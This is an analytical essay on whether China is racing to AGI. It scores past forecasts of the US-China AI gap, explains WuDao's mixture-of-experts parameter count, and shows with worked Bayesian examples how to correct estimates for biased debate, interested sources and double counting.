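In the LessWrong thread, the contributor asked Lovely what evidence would change his mind. Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as concentrating a large amount of the country's compute in projects that the state owns or commissions. He cited *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future in which China builds an enormous data centre beside a nuclear power station. A single group of companies then uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to the site.

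The contributor objected that this set the bar too high and said there was already a race, with or without centralisation. Another commenter asked for even moderately strong evidence that Chinese laboratories or the Party wanted AGI, rather than just useful AI that kept pace with the West. The contributor pointed to the quality of Chinese models. The commenter replied, correctly, that people can want very good language models without believing in AGI.

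Applying Lovely's test to the United States strengthens the objection. No American project comes near his threshold, yet several American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI as fast as they can. The test would therefore also miss a race among Chinese companies. It is a reasonable test for governments, and Lovely offered to discuss other thresholds, but nobody in the thread proposed any.

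In February 2026 Chan suggested three signs of a race to AGI that would appear earlier than a national megaproject. The first is how Beijing treats imported chips. A government that thought AGI was close would have taken as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, but Beijing hesitated, weighing the needs of its AI laboratories against those of its chip industry. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because the delay left Chinese laboratories without chips they badly need. It doesn't rule out a slower pursuit, since officials who expected AGI in 2040 might well accept a few years with fewer chips now to avoid depending on American ones later.

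Chan's second sign is close to Lovely's test. China is building a national computing network, but the head of its National Data Administration describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres. Chan saw no evidence that the state was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. In October Rendall and colleagues added that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race were still missing. Outsiders can't rule out a secret project, but it would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them. Chan also thinks that a government hiding one would probably stop executives from talking about AGI at conferences.

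The third sign would be a move away from open-weight models, since a country that expected a decisive advantage from AI would be unlikely to give its best models away. This sign is weaker evidence than the other two, because a country that is behind has fewer secrets to protect and can gain users by publishing its models. It may also be the first to change. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, even though the press had reported that Beijing was considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in the same month. If Beijing does impose limits, they would be stronger evidence of a race if they covered only the strongest general models than if they covered all advanced technology, because many governments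 restrict exports of valuable technology without racing to AGI.

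## How past judgements of Chinese AI turned out

Some forecasts about Chinese AI can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. Quoting a few bad ones proves little. The LessWrong contributor's appendix lists people who rated China too low, but a critic of the race narrative could easily list people who rated it too high. A fair record must select judgements by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out.

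The table below includes only judgements made between 2017 and mid-2025 in which a named person or publication either put a date or a length of time on China's position or said which country's model was better. This excludes the unnamed people in the military and Silicon Valley who, according to CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), scoffed at Beijing's 2017 plan. It also excludes Eric Schmidt's warning that China would lead if the United States didn't spend billions more on research, reported by Vanian (2020) in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China’s “high-tech authoritarianism”*, because checking it would require agreement on whether the United States had spent enough.

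The main yardstick for past judgements is Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind. It suits recent judgements better than old ones, because in 2018 people who said "AI" often meant face recognition or mobile payments, which Epoch's index doesn't measure.

### The early forecasts

Two sources give different accounts of Schmidt's 2017 forecast, and neither version came true. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, quote him as saying that China would have caught up by 2020 and would be better by 2025. The World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017), apparently describing the same talk, has him saying that America would keep its lead for another five years. These can't both be his own forecast. He may have been summarising Beijing's plan when he gave the 2020 and 2025 dates,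 since the plan had targets for those years.

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, predicted in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that China would have a slight lead within five years. According to *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), he also put the United States at least ten years ahead in fundamental research, but thought this gave it little advantage because researchers publish their work. He was right that Chinese companies could follow quickly. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 in little more than four months, even though OpenAI had kept its methods secret. But this made China a close second rather than the leader he had predicted.

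In August 2020, Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison warned that China might overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade (Allison and Schmidt (2020), *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, Belfer Center website). They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor". They pointed out that WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China while Apple Pay had 22 million in America, that Chinese teams took the top five places in a face recognition contest, and that China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents. They also wrote that brain power matters more than computing power. That looks wrong now that Chinese laboratories are so short of chips.

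They did say that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were mainly about putting existing AI to use, and that the United States would have it if progress came from breakthroughs. Language models were a breakthrough, so the American lead since then is roughly what they predicted for that case. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding doubts that China would have the advantage even in putting existing AI to use, because it has been slow to adopt earlier digital technologies.

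### The record

Low ratings of China became more common after ChatGPT. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article, that Chinese language models were years behind. The following year Schmidt said in an interview that the United States was "two or three years probably" ahead (quoted in CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). In November 2024 Gwern set out what he called an extreme bear case in *The State of Chinese AI*.

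| When | Who | Claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | Schmidt | China catches up by 2020 and is better by 2025 | Every frontier model since 2023 was American | Too high |
| 2018 | Lee | China has a slight lead by 2023 | China was behind in 2023 | Too high |
| Aug 2020 | Allison and Schmidt | China is on course to overtake the US in applying AI within a decade | Deadline is 2030 | Open |
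| Summer 2021 | Tom's Hardware | China's WuDao 2.0 is probably better than GPT-3 | Its builders passed GPT-3 a year later, with a different model | Too high |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Chinese language models are at least two or three years behind | Largest gap measured since 2023 was 14 months | Too low |
| 2024 | Schmidt | The US is two or three years ahead | As above | Too low |
| Nov 2024 | Gwern | China keeps being about six months behind | Average gap was seven months | About right |
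| Late 2024 | Schmidt | China has caught up or is very close | Smallest gap measured was four months | Slightly too high |
| Jan 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek's V3 is close to US models seven to ten months older | Average gap was seven months | About right |
| March 2025 | CSIS | A US lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic | Most estimates for 2026 were four to eight months | Right so far |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | By mid-2026 China is six months behind and begins pooling its AI companies' work under the state | Kimi K3 was five or six months behind, with no sign of such pooling | Right on the gap, too high on the state's effort |

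*AI 2027* is a scenario and didn't claim that each event would happen on time, but its assumptions about China are still worth checking against what happened. It was roughly right about what Chinese laboratories could do, and has so far been wrong about how the government would respond.

The table is too small to give a reliable rate of error, and people quote bold judgements more often than dull ones, which may have been more accurate. Still, the judgements before 2022 that can be scored overestimated China, those from 2023 to mid-2024 underestimated it, and the later ones were mostly close. The overestimates and underestimates were similar in size. Lee expected a slight Chinese lead in 2023, when China may have been as much as 14 months behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding overestimated China's lag by at least ten months, based on their lower figure of two years.

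Schmidt contributed to four of the 11 judgements. He also told Congress, while he chaired the national commission on AI, that America was only one to two years ahead (USNI News' *U.S. Holds Slim Edge over China in Artificial Intelligence*). He based his 2024 estimate of a two-to-three-year lead on China's shortage of chips and the sanctions (Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). Before the end of the year he had withdrawn it, citing Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model (CEOInterviews), and said that China had caught up within six months (Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*). Most of the gap he thought had closed probably never existed, since Chinese laboratories almost certainly didn't gain two years in six months.

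Schmidt's case is also a problem for the view that speakers' interests explain their judgements of China. He had much the same reasons to talk China up throughout, yet he overestimated Chinese AI in 2017 and underestimated it in 2024.

### WuDao 2.0 and the parameter count

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, announced WuDao 2.0 in summer 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called it "flat out enormous". Tom's Hardware's *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist* said WuDao was probably better than the American models because it had more parameters.

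That inference works fairly well for "dense" models like GPT-3, which use all their parameters on every token, so more parameters mean more computation. WuDao, however, was a mixture of experts. *HetuMoE* (2022) explains that in this design a small gating network sends each token to only a few of many "experts". Developers can therefore make the model much bigger by adding experts, while the computation per token stays almost constant. *FastMoE* (2021) describes the software that the academy developed for such models, whose size is proportional to their number of experts.

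WuDao's builders later explained where the 1.75 trillion came from, in Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*. They had started with a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. Suppose that each expert is a copy of the same part of the original model, containing x billion parameters. Then

(4.8 − x) + 480x = 1,750

which gives x ≈ 3.6. If the gate chooses one expert, each token passes through 4.8 billion parameters. If it chooses two, each token passes through about 8.4 billion. GPT-3 uses 175 billion every time. WuDao may therefore have been ten times the size of GPT-3 while doing between a twentieth and a thirty-sixth of the work on each token. This is only an illustration, because the builders don't say there how many experts the gate chose, but any small number leads to the same conclusion.

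The same was true of other Chinese models of the time. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists how much computation developers used to train them. Alibaba's M6-T had a trillion parameters, about four times as many as Yuan 1.0, a dense model from the server maker Inspur. But Inspur used about 75 times as much computation to train Yuan 1.0 as Alibaba used for M6-T.

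The extra experts let a model store more, but the Tsinghua team notes that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense ones of the same size. DeepSeek later used the design effectively in V3, and developers now often give both total and active parameter counts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time.

WuDao was also overhyped in other ways. Ding and Xiao point out that reporters described a single model that could do everything from writing text to predicting protein shapes, when "WuDao 2.0" was really a family of separate models. No paper clearly described the largest one, so outsiders couldn't assess it properly. The 2023 Foreign Affairs article repeats most of this, but its explanation of the parameter count is wrong or at least confusing. It says WuDao reached that count by combining predictions from a series of models, whereas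 the builders describe the 1.75-trillion-parameter model as one sparse model.

The Tsinghua team's next model, GLM-130B, was dense and had less than a thirteenth as many parameters as WuDao. By July 2022 it had slightly outscored GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test. Zhipu, which now makes some of China's best models, had paid for the computing. An analyst who rightly dismissed WuDao and then stopped following the people behind it would have missed these important developments.

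### The 2023 Foreign Affairs article

In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding estimated how far Chinese language models lagged and argued that regulating AI in America would not give China the lead. Their argument about regulation could be right even if their estimate of the lag was wrong.

They took the figure of "at least two or three years" from Chinese AI researchers they had spoken to. Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao had written that top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best in the West. They based that partly on benchmarks and partly on parameter counts, though they warned about WuDao's parameter count in the same paper. Their sample ended in 2022, so GPT-4's release in March 2023 could explain some of the change. Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations probably explains some more. Even so, moving from "not far behind" to "years, not months" in two months suggests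 that nobody had a good way to measure the gap.

The estimate was less careless than it looks now. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and GLM-130B outscored it on the knowledge test just over two years later, so on that one test China was about two years behind in mid-2022. But the estimate was wrong as a forecast of how long China would need to catch up. A two-year lag would have meant matching GPT-4 in March 2025, but by January 2025 China had DeepSeek's R1, which scored 139 on Epoch's index, well above the first GPT-4's 126.

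Their argument about regulation had several supports besides the lag:

- **Dependence on foreign research.** They compared China to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. This has held up well. ChinaTalk used the same comparison in late 2026, with an estimate that following the Americans halves China's lag.
- **Chips.** They found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three on Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories are still short of good chips.
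- **Rules in China.** A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that China's language models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine would suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The article also warned about draft rules that would make developers verify that their training data was true. Beijing softened its rules that July, and censorship didn't stop DeepSeek, so this part has aged badly.

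The conclusion still holds for modest rules, because a lag of six or seven months is far longer than the few days' delay that Scott Alexander thought testing and reporting requirements might cause. It doesn't hold for a one-year slowdown, which would have been shorter than a lead of two or three years but is longer than the actual lead. Nobody can settle the matter from experience, because Congress never passed the kind of law the three had in mind.

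80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". His estimate is close to the measured gap, but it isn't a good reason to oppose a rule that causes a three-day delay.

### Gwern's bear case

Gwern wrote his bear case on Chinese AI to counter people who thought China could overtake the West at any moment. He argued that China had plenty of Nvidia chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands of H100s, but that they were split into small lots that nobody could combine to train a frontier model. As a result, he said, Chinese companies made cheap copies of Western products and earned almost nothing. He thought fear of failure and of the Party discouraged anything bolder, so lifting the sanctions wouldn't change much. He expected Chinese laboratories to match each achievement only after the leading laboratories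 had moved on.

Unusually, he also told readers how to check his judgement. In May 2025, six months later, they should ask where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate came from. Many people would have said DeepSeek, whose R1 appeared two months after he wrote. He also suggested asking whether the papers they were reading were in Mandarin, which is a much easier test for him to pass. After 12 months, they should ask whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China. A comparison in American Affairs of Guizhou with xAI's Memphis site suggests it wasn't. After 18 months, they should ask whether they used a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better. In May 2026 the best Chinese models were still months behind.

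So Gwern passed two of his three tests and arguably failed the other. But these tests mostly measure whether China has taken the lead. They can show that people who expected China to leap ahead were wrong, but someone who expected China to stay close behind, and thought this dangerous, would also have passed the last two.

His explanation was less accurate than his forecast. He thought companies such as Alibaba were unwilling to spend on the scale required, but Alibaba has since announced a plan to invest over $53 billion. He said the research aimed to get more out of existing models rather than produce anything new, but DeepSeek's V3 contained real innovations in efficiency. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, many more than the lots of a dozen or a thousand he described. He admitted that he knew no Mandarin and didn't hold the view "too strongly". His claim about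 sanctions remains untested because the United States has kept most of them.

State of AI predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. This prediction would test the opposite view just as clearly. In late November 2026 the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Older cases

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Americans have a history of overestimating their competitors, and gave the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" as examples. In the 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers, and then missiles, much faster than the United States. At an air show in 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once. Spy planes and satellites later showed that the United States was ahead in both.

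Japan is the usual example from computing. In 1982 its government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. The project alarmed American computer scientists but produced no machine that threatened their industry. Frey (2020), in *China Won’t Win the Race for AI Dominance*, begins with an American panel that looked at Japan's new computers in 1988 and lost "any illusions" that the United States still had a wide lead. Frey's prediction about China has held so far, but anyone who had concluded from the Japanese case that Chinese AI would come to nothing would have been badly wrong.

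The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of the opposite error, underestimating a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, when the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Soviet spies had stolen American designs, and Soviet scientists knew that such a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

These cases show that well-informed people can overestimate or underestimate a secretive rival, but not which error is more common. The list has three overestimates and one underestimate, and including the Sputnik launch of 1957, which surprised much of the American public, would add a second underestimate. Historians also remember these cases because the mistakes were large, and they write less about estimates that were correct.

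A historical analogy is more useful when the cause of the original mistake also applies to AI. This is true of the atomic bomb, because a follower who knows that something works can save years. DeepSeek was in that position once OpenAI had shown o1, while Japan had pursued an unproven method. But a country with a few atomic bombs is dangerous even if its rival has better ones, whereas matching last year's language model may matter much less. The missile gap is a better analogy for the Chinese government's plans than for Chinese models, because outsiders can test many of the models.

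### Why both errors keep happening

Qian blames exaggerated views of China partly on three confusions: people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and examples for the whole. The dates Schmidt gave in 2017 look like the first confusion if he took them from Beijing's plan. Allison and Schmidt counted patents and graduates, and journalists counted WuDao's parameters, all of which are resources. Observers at the air show mistook an example for the whole when they saw the bombers.

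People underrate China through similar shortcuts. The Beijing Academy published a survey paper with plagiarised sections in 2022, and Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot in 2023 went poorly. Both were embarrassing, but neither came from the laboratories that would matter most by 2025. None of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao studied came from DeepSeek or Moonshot, because neither company existed before 2023, so even an analyst who had judged every Chinese laboratory correctly at the end of 2022 could have been surprised by what followed.

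People also tend to change their minds at dramatic moments, which can be unrepresentative. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. On private benchmarks, the best open models now perform as the best closed models did eight to ten months earlier. The comparison isn't strictly between China and the United States, but it suggests that anyone who formed their view of Chinese AI in the week of R1's release did so when the gap looked unusually small.

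Some scholars think that underestimating and overestimating Chinese AI both stem from how Western writers imagine Asia. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (Big Data & Society, 2024) applies to talk of an AI arms race the idea of techno-Orientalism, which holds that Western writing casts the East as both technologically backward and hyper-technological. A writer who thinks in these terms might see Chinese engineers as copiers one year and as an unstoppable force the next. McInerney argues that coverage of Chinese AI revives old fears of being overrun by China, and compares it with the American panic over Japanese cars in the 1980s.

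The idea fits the record, but perhaps too easily, because if it can explain both overestimates and underestimates, no pattern of errors could count against it. Americans also made both kinds of mistake about the Soviet Union, so these mistakes don't require a stereotype about Asia. The Foreign Affairs article's figure of two or three years came from Chinese researchers, while Lee, who was born in Taiwan and built part of his career in Beijing, erred in the other direction.

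McInerney says the article doesn't examine AI in China, so it can't show whether fears of Chinese AI were larger than the facts justified. Its evidence comes mainly from American news stories of 2022 and 2023, which McInerney found through daily alerts for phrases such as "China US AI competition", a search that would naturally turn up stories about a contest. The article's argument about harm doesn't depend on whether the fears were justified. Two men killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, in Detroit in 1982 amid anger at Japanese car makers, and such hostility would have been wrong even if every estimate of Japanese industry had been accurate.

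An experiment could test whether the stereotype affects estimates of Chinese AI. Researchers could give policy analysts the same benchmark results and company history, vary only whether the laboratory is said to be in China, France or South Korea, and ask how far behind it will be in two years. If the stereotype matters, analysts should rate the Chinese laboratory differently from the French one. The South Korean laboratory would help show whether they were reacting to Asia or to China in particular.

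## What a slanted debate should change in one's estimate

Someone who becomes convinced that Americans keep underestimating China may raise their estimate of it, and someone convinced that lobbyists inflate the threat may lower theirs. Either change can be reasonable only if the slant is real, it affected the sources behind that person's estimate, and nobody has already corrected for it.

### When the inference works

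When the LessWrong contributor asked forum members to update on China, one commenter asked what they had been wrong about, and "what specifically is the correct version we should update to". The request was fair, because a debate is slanted on a particular question at a particular time. Commentators mostly rated Chinese models too low in 2023 and became more accurate later, so a reader who still relies on articles from 2023 should probably raise their estimate of Chinese models, while one who relies on tests from 2026 doesn't have that reason to.

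Even if the debate is slanted, that matters only to people who relied on the slanted sources. Suppose one person took their view of Chinese AI from forum posts, and another based theirs on a year of giving Chinese and American models the same programming tasks. If the forum underrated China, only the first person has reason to change their estimate.

It's also risky to infer one's own error from a group's average. Richards Heuer writes in his handbook for CIA analysts (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) that experiments on bias reveal the tendencies of groups but can't predict how a particular individual will think. Gwern, for instance, was about right on the lag in November 2024, and adjusting his estimate for other people's mistakes would have made it worse.

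### What a measurement leaves for the correction to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains why opinions matter less once one has direct evidence. Imagine a sprinkler that usually runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night is a reason to walk carefully. But once someone knows whether the sprinkler is on, the hour tells them nothing more about the pavement. Statisticians say that the state of the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day. In symbols, with A for the slippery pavement, B for night and C for the running sprinkler:

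P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

Yudkowsky applies this to experts. True claims tend to have evidence for them, and experts believe them because they have seen that evidence. People can learn a lot from expert opinion before they see the evidence themselves but much less afterwards, so a slant in that opinion does less harm once they have seen it.

Suppose an analyst has read the commentators but no test results, and expects Chinese models to be 12 months behind, with a standard deviation of 6. Roughly, the analyst thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the lag is between 6 and 18 months. Then a measurement puts the lag at 8 months, with a standard deviation of 2. If both uncertainties follow the usual bell curve and the errors are independent, the best estimate is a weighted average in which each figure's weight is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The weights are 1/36 and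 1/4, so the measurement counts nine times as much as the first guess:

(1 × 12 + 9 × 8) / 10 = 8.4 months

Now suppose the analyst decides that the commentators underrated China, and moves the first guess from 12 months to 6:

(1 × 6 + 9 × 8) / 10 = 7.8 months

A six-month correction changed the analyst's estimate by 0.6 months, or less than three weeks. Further argument about whether the commentators were biased would not change it by more than that.

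A slant in the measurement matters far more than a slant in the debate. If the testers had chosen tasks that suit American models, and a fair test would have given 6 months instead of 8, the answer would fall by 1.8 months, three times the effect of the six-month correction to the first guess. It therefore makes sense to check the choice of tests for slant before checking the commentators.

Experts' opinions still have some value after test results are published, because people who train models notice things that are hard to capture in a score, such as how a model behaves when a long job goes wrong. This is a reason to ask them what they noticed, but only a weak reason to adjust one's estimate for what their profession has tended to think about China.

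### Where there is little to measure

The correction matters more as the measurement gets worse. The table repeats the example with less reliable measurements, all of which still give 8 months.

| Standard deviation of the measurement | Weight on the first guess | Answer from a first guess of 12 | Answer from a first guess of 6 | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10% | 8.4 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
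| 6 months | 50% | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 80% | 11.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

Forecasts belong towards the bottom of the table. A good measurement of today's lag is only a rough guide to the lag in three years, because export controls might tighten or a Chinese company might find a better method. If the change in the lag by then has a standard deviation of 8 months, the measurement's standard deviation as a forecast is √(2² + 8²), or about 8.2 months. The same six-month correction would then move the forecast by almost four months.

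Intentions are even harder to judge than capabilities. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that the more ambiguous the data, the more people's existing theories shape how they read them. He also proposed that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. If he is right, the usual corrections for capability and intention may run in opposite directions. A reader of the 2023 commentary should have raised their estimate of Chinese models, and perhaps lowered their estimate of how hostile Beijing was and how closely it directed its companies. But Jervis offered his claim about hostility as an impression. He wrote that there "seem to be more cases" of this error than of its opposite, and he didn't count them.

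American officials once tried a correction of this kind on the Soviet Union. In 1976 the government gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, the intelligence data that its own analysts had used and asked for a second opinion. Officials had some reason to do this, because the Soviet atomic bomb had come as a surprise. *Team B*, an article about the panel, adds that the Soviet hydrogen bomb came only four years later and that the American nuclear monopoly "eroded faster than expected".

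According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B's report gave prominence to the view that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. The report's conclusions then influenced official estimates of Soviet intentions. Team B was also alarmed by Soviet defences, and described Soviet research on missile defence and beam weapons as "of a magnitude that is difficult to overestimate". The Los Angeles Times (1993) wrote that the panel had overestimated it. By then, Congress's auditors had concluded that Americans had overestimated both the number and the effectiveness of Soviet air defences. Team B had no better measurements than the official analysts. It mostly started from a different guess, and the data on intentions were so weak that this was enough to change the answer substantially.

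Finding no evidence of a secret project is also hard to interpret. Heuer distinguishes unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the same handbook, he points out that a well-planned deception shouldn't leave evidence that is easy to find, so analysts can't rule out deception just because they haven't seen any.

Finding no public signs of a secret Chinese project to build AGI should lower one's estimate that it exists by an amount that depends on how visible it would have been. Suppose someone gives such a project a 10 per cent chance of existing, and a 60 per cent chance of leaving public signs if it does, such as advanced chips that no company can account for. If they search and find no signs, their estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. If the project would have had only a 10 per cent chance of leaving signs, their estimate should fall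 only to about 9 per cent. People who disagree about a secret project would do better to argue about how visible it would be than about which side has been naive.

People also tend to overlook evidence they can't see. In *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics used a diagram of possible causes to estimate how often each one keeps a car from starting. Some saw a version with three of the seven main branches missing. They should have counted all the cases from those branches under "other problems", but they counted only about half. Someone who knows China mainly through benchmarks and published plans may likewise underestimate whatever isn't in them.

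The possibility of deception by Beijing doesn't make it clear which way to correct one's estimate either. Heuer found in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. Beijing could hide an AGI project from people who think it cares only about adoption, or exaggerate its progress to people who already fear it.

### What an interested party's claim is worth

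Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is likelier under one than under the other. Heuer calls this diagnosticity and illustrates it with a patient's high temperature. Doctors learn little from it about which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause one. He also gives the example of Saddam Hussein announcing whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing. Saddam might say that he would retaliate and then not do it, or the reverse, so in this example the announcement has no value as evidence.

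A company that gains from fear of China isn't quite in Saddam's position, but it may be close. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is about to overtake the United States. An American AI company then says that it is. The company would have said so with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.8 if it were false, because the claim helps it win contracts either way. The new probability is

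(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

So a lobbyist's alarm should raise one's estimate from 20 per cent to 22. Critics of the race narrative are right that such an alarm is very weak evidence. But lowering the estimate would make sense only if one thought lobbyists were more likely to raise the alarm when it is false.

The company's silence would be more informative. If it would normally say that China is about to overtake, but this time doesn't, the estimate should fall from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

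Statements against the speaker's interest should change one's estimate much more. Suppose a campaigner for a pause, who would prefer to report that China is far behind, says that it is about to overtake. If the campaigner would say this with probability 0.3 when it is true and 0.03 when it is false, one's belief that it is true should rise from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. The change is large because the campaigner, who rarely says this in either case, is ten times as likely to say it when it is true.

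A speaker's interest can be hard to identify. When Katrina Mulligan said that OpenAI hadn't expected a Chinese company to catch up first, she was admitting a mistake, which companies usually avoid. But OpenAI also uses Chinese competition to argue for policies it wants, so the admission was partly in its interest. Dario Amodei's praise for DeepSeek's engineers went more clearly against his interest, because saying that DeepSeek had only smuggled chips and copied American methods would have suited his argument for export controls.

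None of this applies to evidence that others can check for themselves, such as the performance of an open-weight model.

Discounting a claim is harder than it sounds. Heuer thought that knowing a source may be trying to manipulate us doesn't necessarily reduce the impact of what it tells us. He also describes experiments in which people received false feedback about their skill at a task. Many kept the impression it gave them even after the experimenters revealed that the feedback had nothing to do with their performance. By then they had thought of reasons why they should be good or bad at the task, and those reasons still seemed plausible. Similarly, someone who hears that China is winning because it has more electricity may remember the explanation long after learning that the speaker sells power equipment.

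How loudly people argue is also a poor guide. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that an expansive American foreign policy benefits a few groups, who promote it by exaggerating threats, while the costs are spread so thinly across everyone else that few people have a reason to organise against it. Cato is a libertarian think tank that wants a smaller military role for the United States, so it is not neutral. The argument fits military contracts well but AI less well, because Nvidia stands to lose a great deal from one of the policies that fear of China supports.

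How to correct for the exaggeration also depends on its cause. The volume edited by Thrall and Cramer sets out four types of explanation for threat inflation, including domestic politics and psychology. A reader can correct for domestic politics by discounting what lobbyists and candidates say and relying on more neutral sources. This won't remove a psychological slant, because those sources and the reader may share it.

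### Correcting for the same thing twice

If ten companies said that China is about to overtake, and each had reached its view independently, the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would raise the estimate from 20 per cent to about 45 per cent. But if nine of them were repeating the first, the estimate should rise only to 22 per cent, as it would for one company. Heuer warns that reports may agree only because they share an origin, in which case many of them may be no more informative than one.

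Much of the recent talk about Chinese AI stems from DeepSeek's success. It prompted the LessWrong complaint and the accounts of why so many people had been wrong, and it gave people who already opposed regulation a new argument. Someone who counts each of these as a separate reason to rate China higher is counting DeepSeek several times. Jervis similarly argued that governments interpret each event through their existing beliefs and then treat it as new support for them.

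Once everyone says that China is underrated, the common view may already include the correction. For example, a reader might have learned in 2023 that commentators overstated China's lag by about a year, and started subtracting 12 months from their estimates. If those commentators then cut their estimate from 24 months to 8 after seeing DeepSeek, a reader who still subtracts 12 will conclude that China is four months ahead.

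The LessWrong contributor and Eric Schmidt both made milder versions of this mistake when they decided that China had caught up, or nearly so. Jervis thought such reversals were common, and he turned George Santayana's maxim around to say that "those who remember the past are condemned to make the opposite mistakes". His example was Norway, which stayed out of the First World War, expected to stay out of the Second, and joined NATO after that expectation proved wrong.

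Debates do not always correct themselves. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann concluded that the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had failed to challenge President Bush's case for war, although information that undermined the case was available at the time. *Alarums and Excursions* suggests that people are often slow to react to new threats and then stay afraid after the danger has passed. Qian sees something like this in Washington, where she thinks many people are "still living in the DeepSeek shock".

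A reader can check for double counting by asking when and why a source last changed its estimate. A 2026 article that opens with how badly everyone misjudged DeepSeek almost certainly includes the correction already, but one that quotes a lag of two or three years without a date probably doesn't.

### Preparing for a strong rival without believing in one

A government can prepare for a stronger China than it thinks it faces if being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Homeowners likewise buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

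Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that Chinese laboratories are within two months of the frontier. If they are, and the United States is unprepared, it will lose 20 units of whatever officials care about. Preparing would use up 1 unit and prevent the whole loss. The expected loss from not preparing is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so preparing is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 5 per cent. Officials can therefore prepare while believing it 90 per cent likely that China is further behind.

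Jervis qualified his own claim about hostility in the same way. He wrote that even if leaders do see too much hostility in others, correcting for it wouldn't necessarily leave them better off, because they might consider an unnecessary arms race less harmful than trusting an enemy. Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead is partly a judgement about how harmful such mistakes would be.

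The calculation changes if preparing is dangerous. If it also brought a 5 per cent chance of losing 30 units, for example because companies skipped safety work to move faster, the expected loss from preparing would rise from 1 unit to 2.5, and it would no longer be worthwhile. Protecting power stations and hospitals from cyberattack carries little such danger, while racing to build superintelligence may carry a great deal. We also can't safely assume that suspicion between states is always the cautious choice. Jervis observed in *War and Misperception* that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war.

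Reporting a shorter lag than one believes, as a precaution, causes trouble when other people use the figure, because each of them may shorten it again. An analyst who thinks China is eight months behind might write six to be safe. An official who reads six might plan for four, and a senator who hears four might tell voters two. The public figure would then be a quarter of the analyst's estimate, without any new evidence about China.

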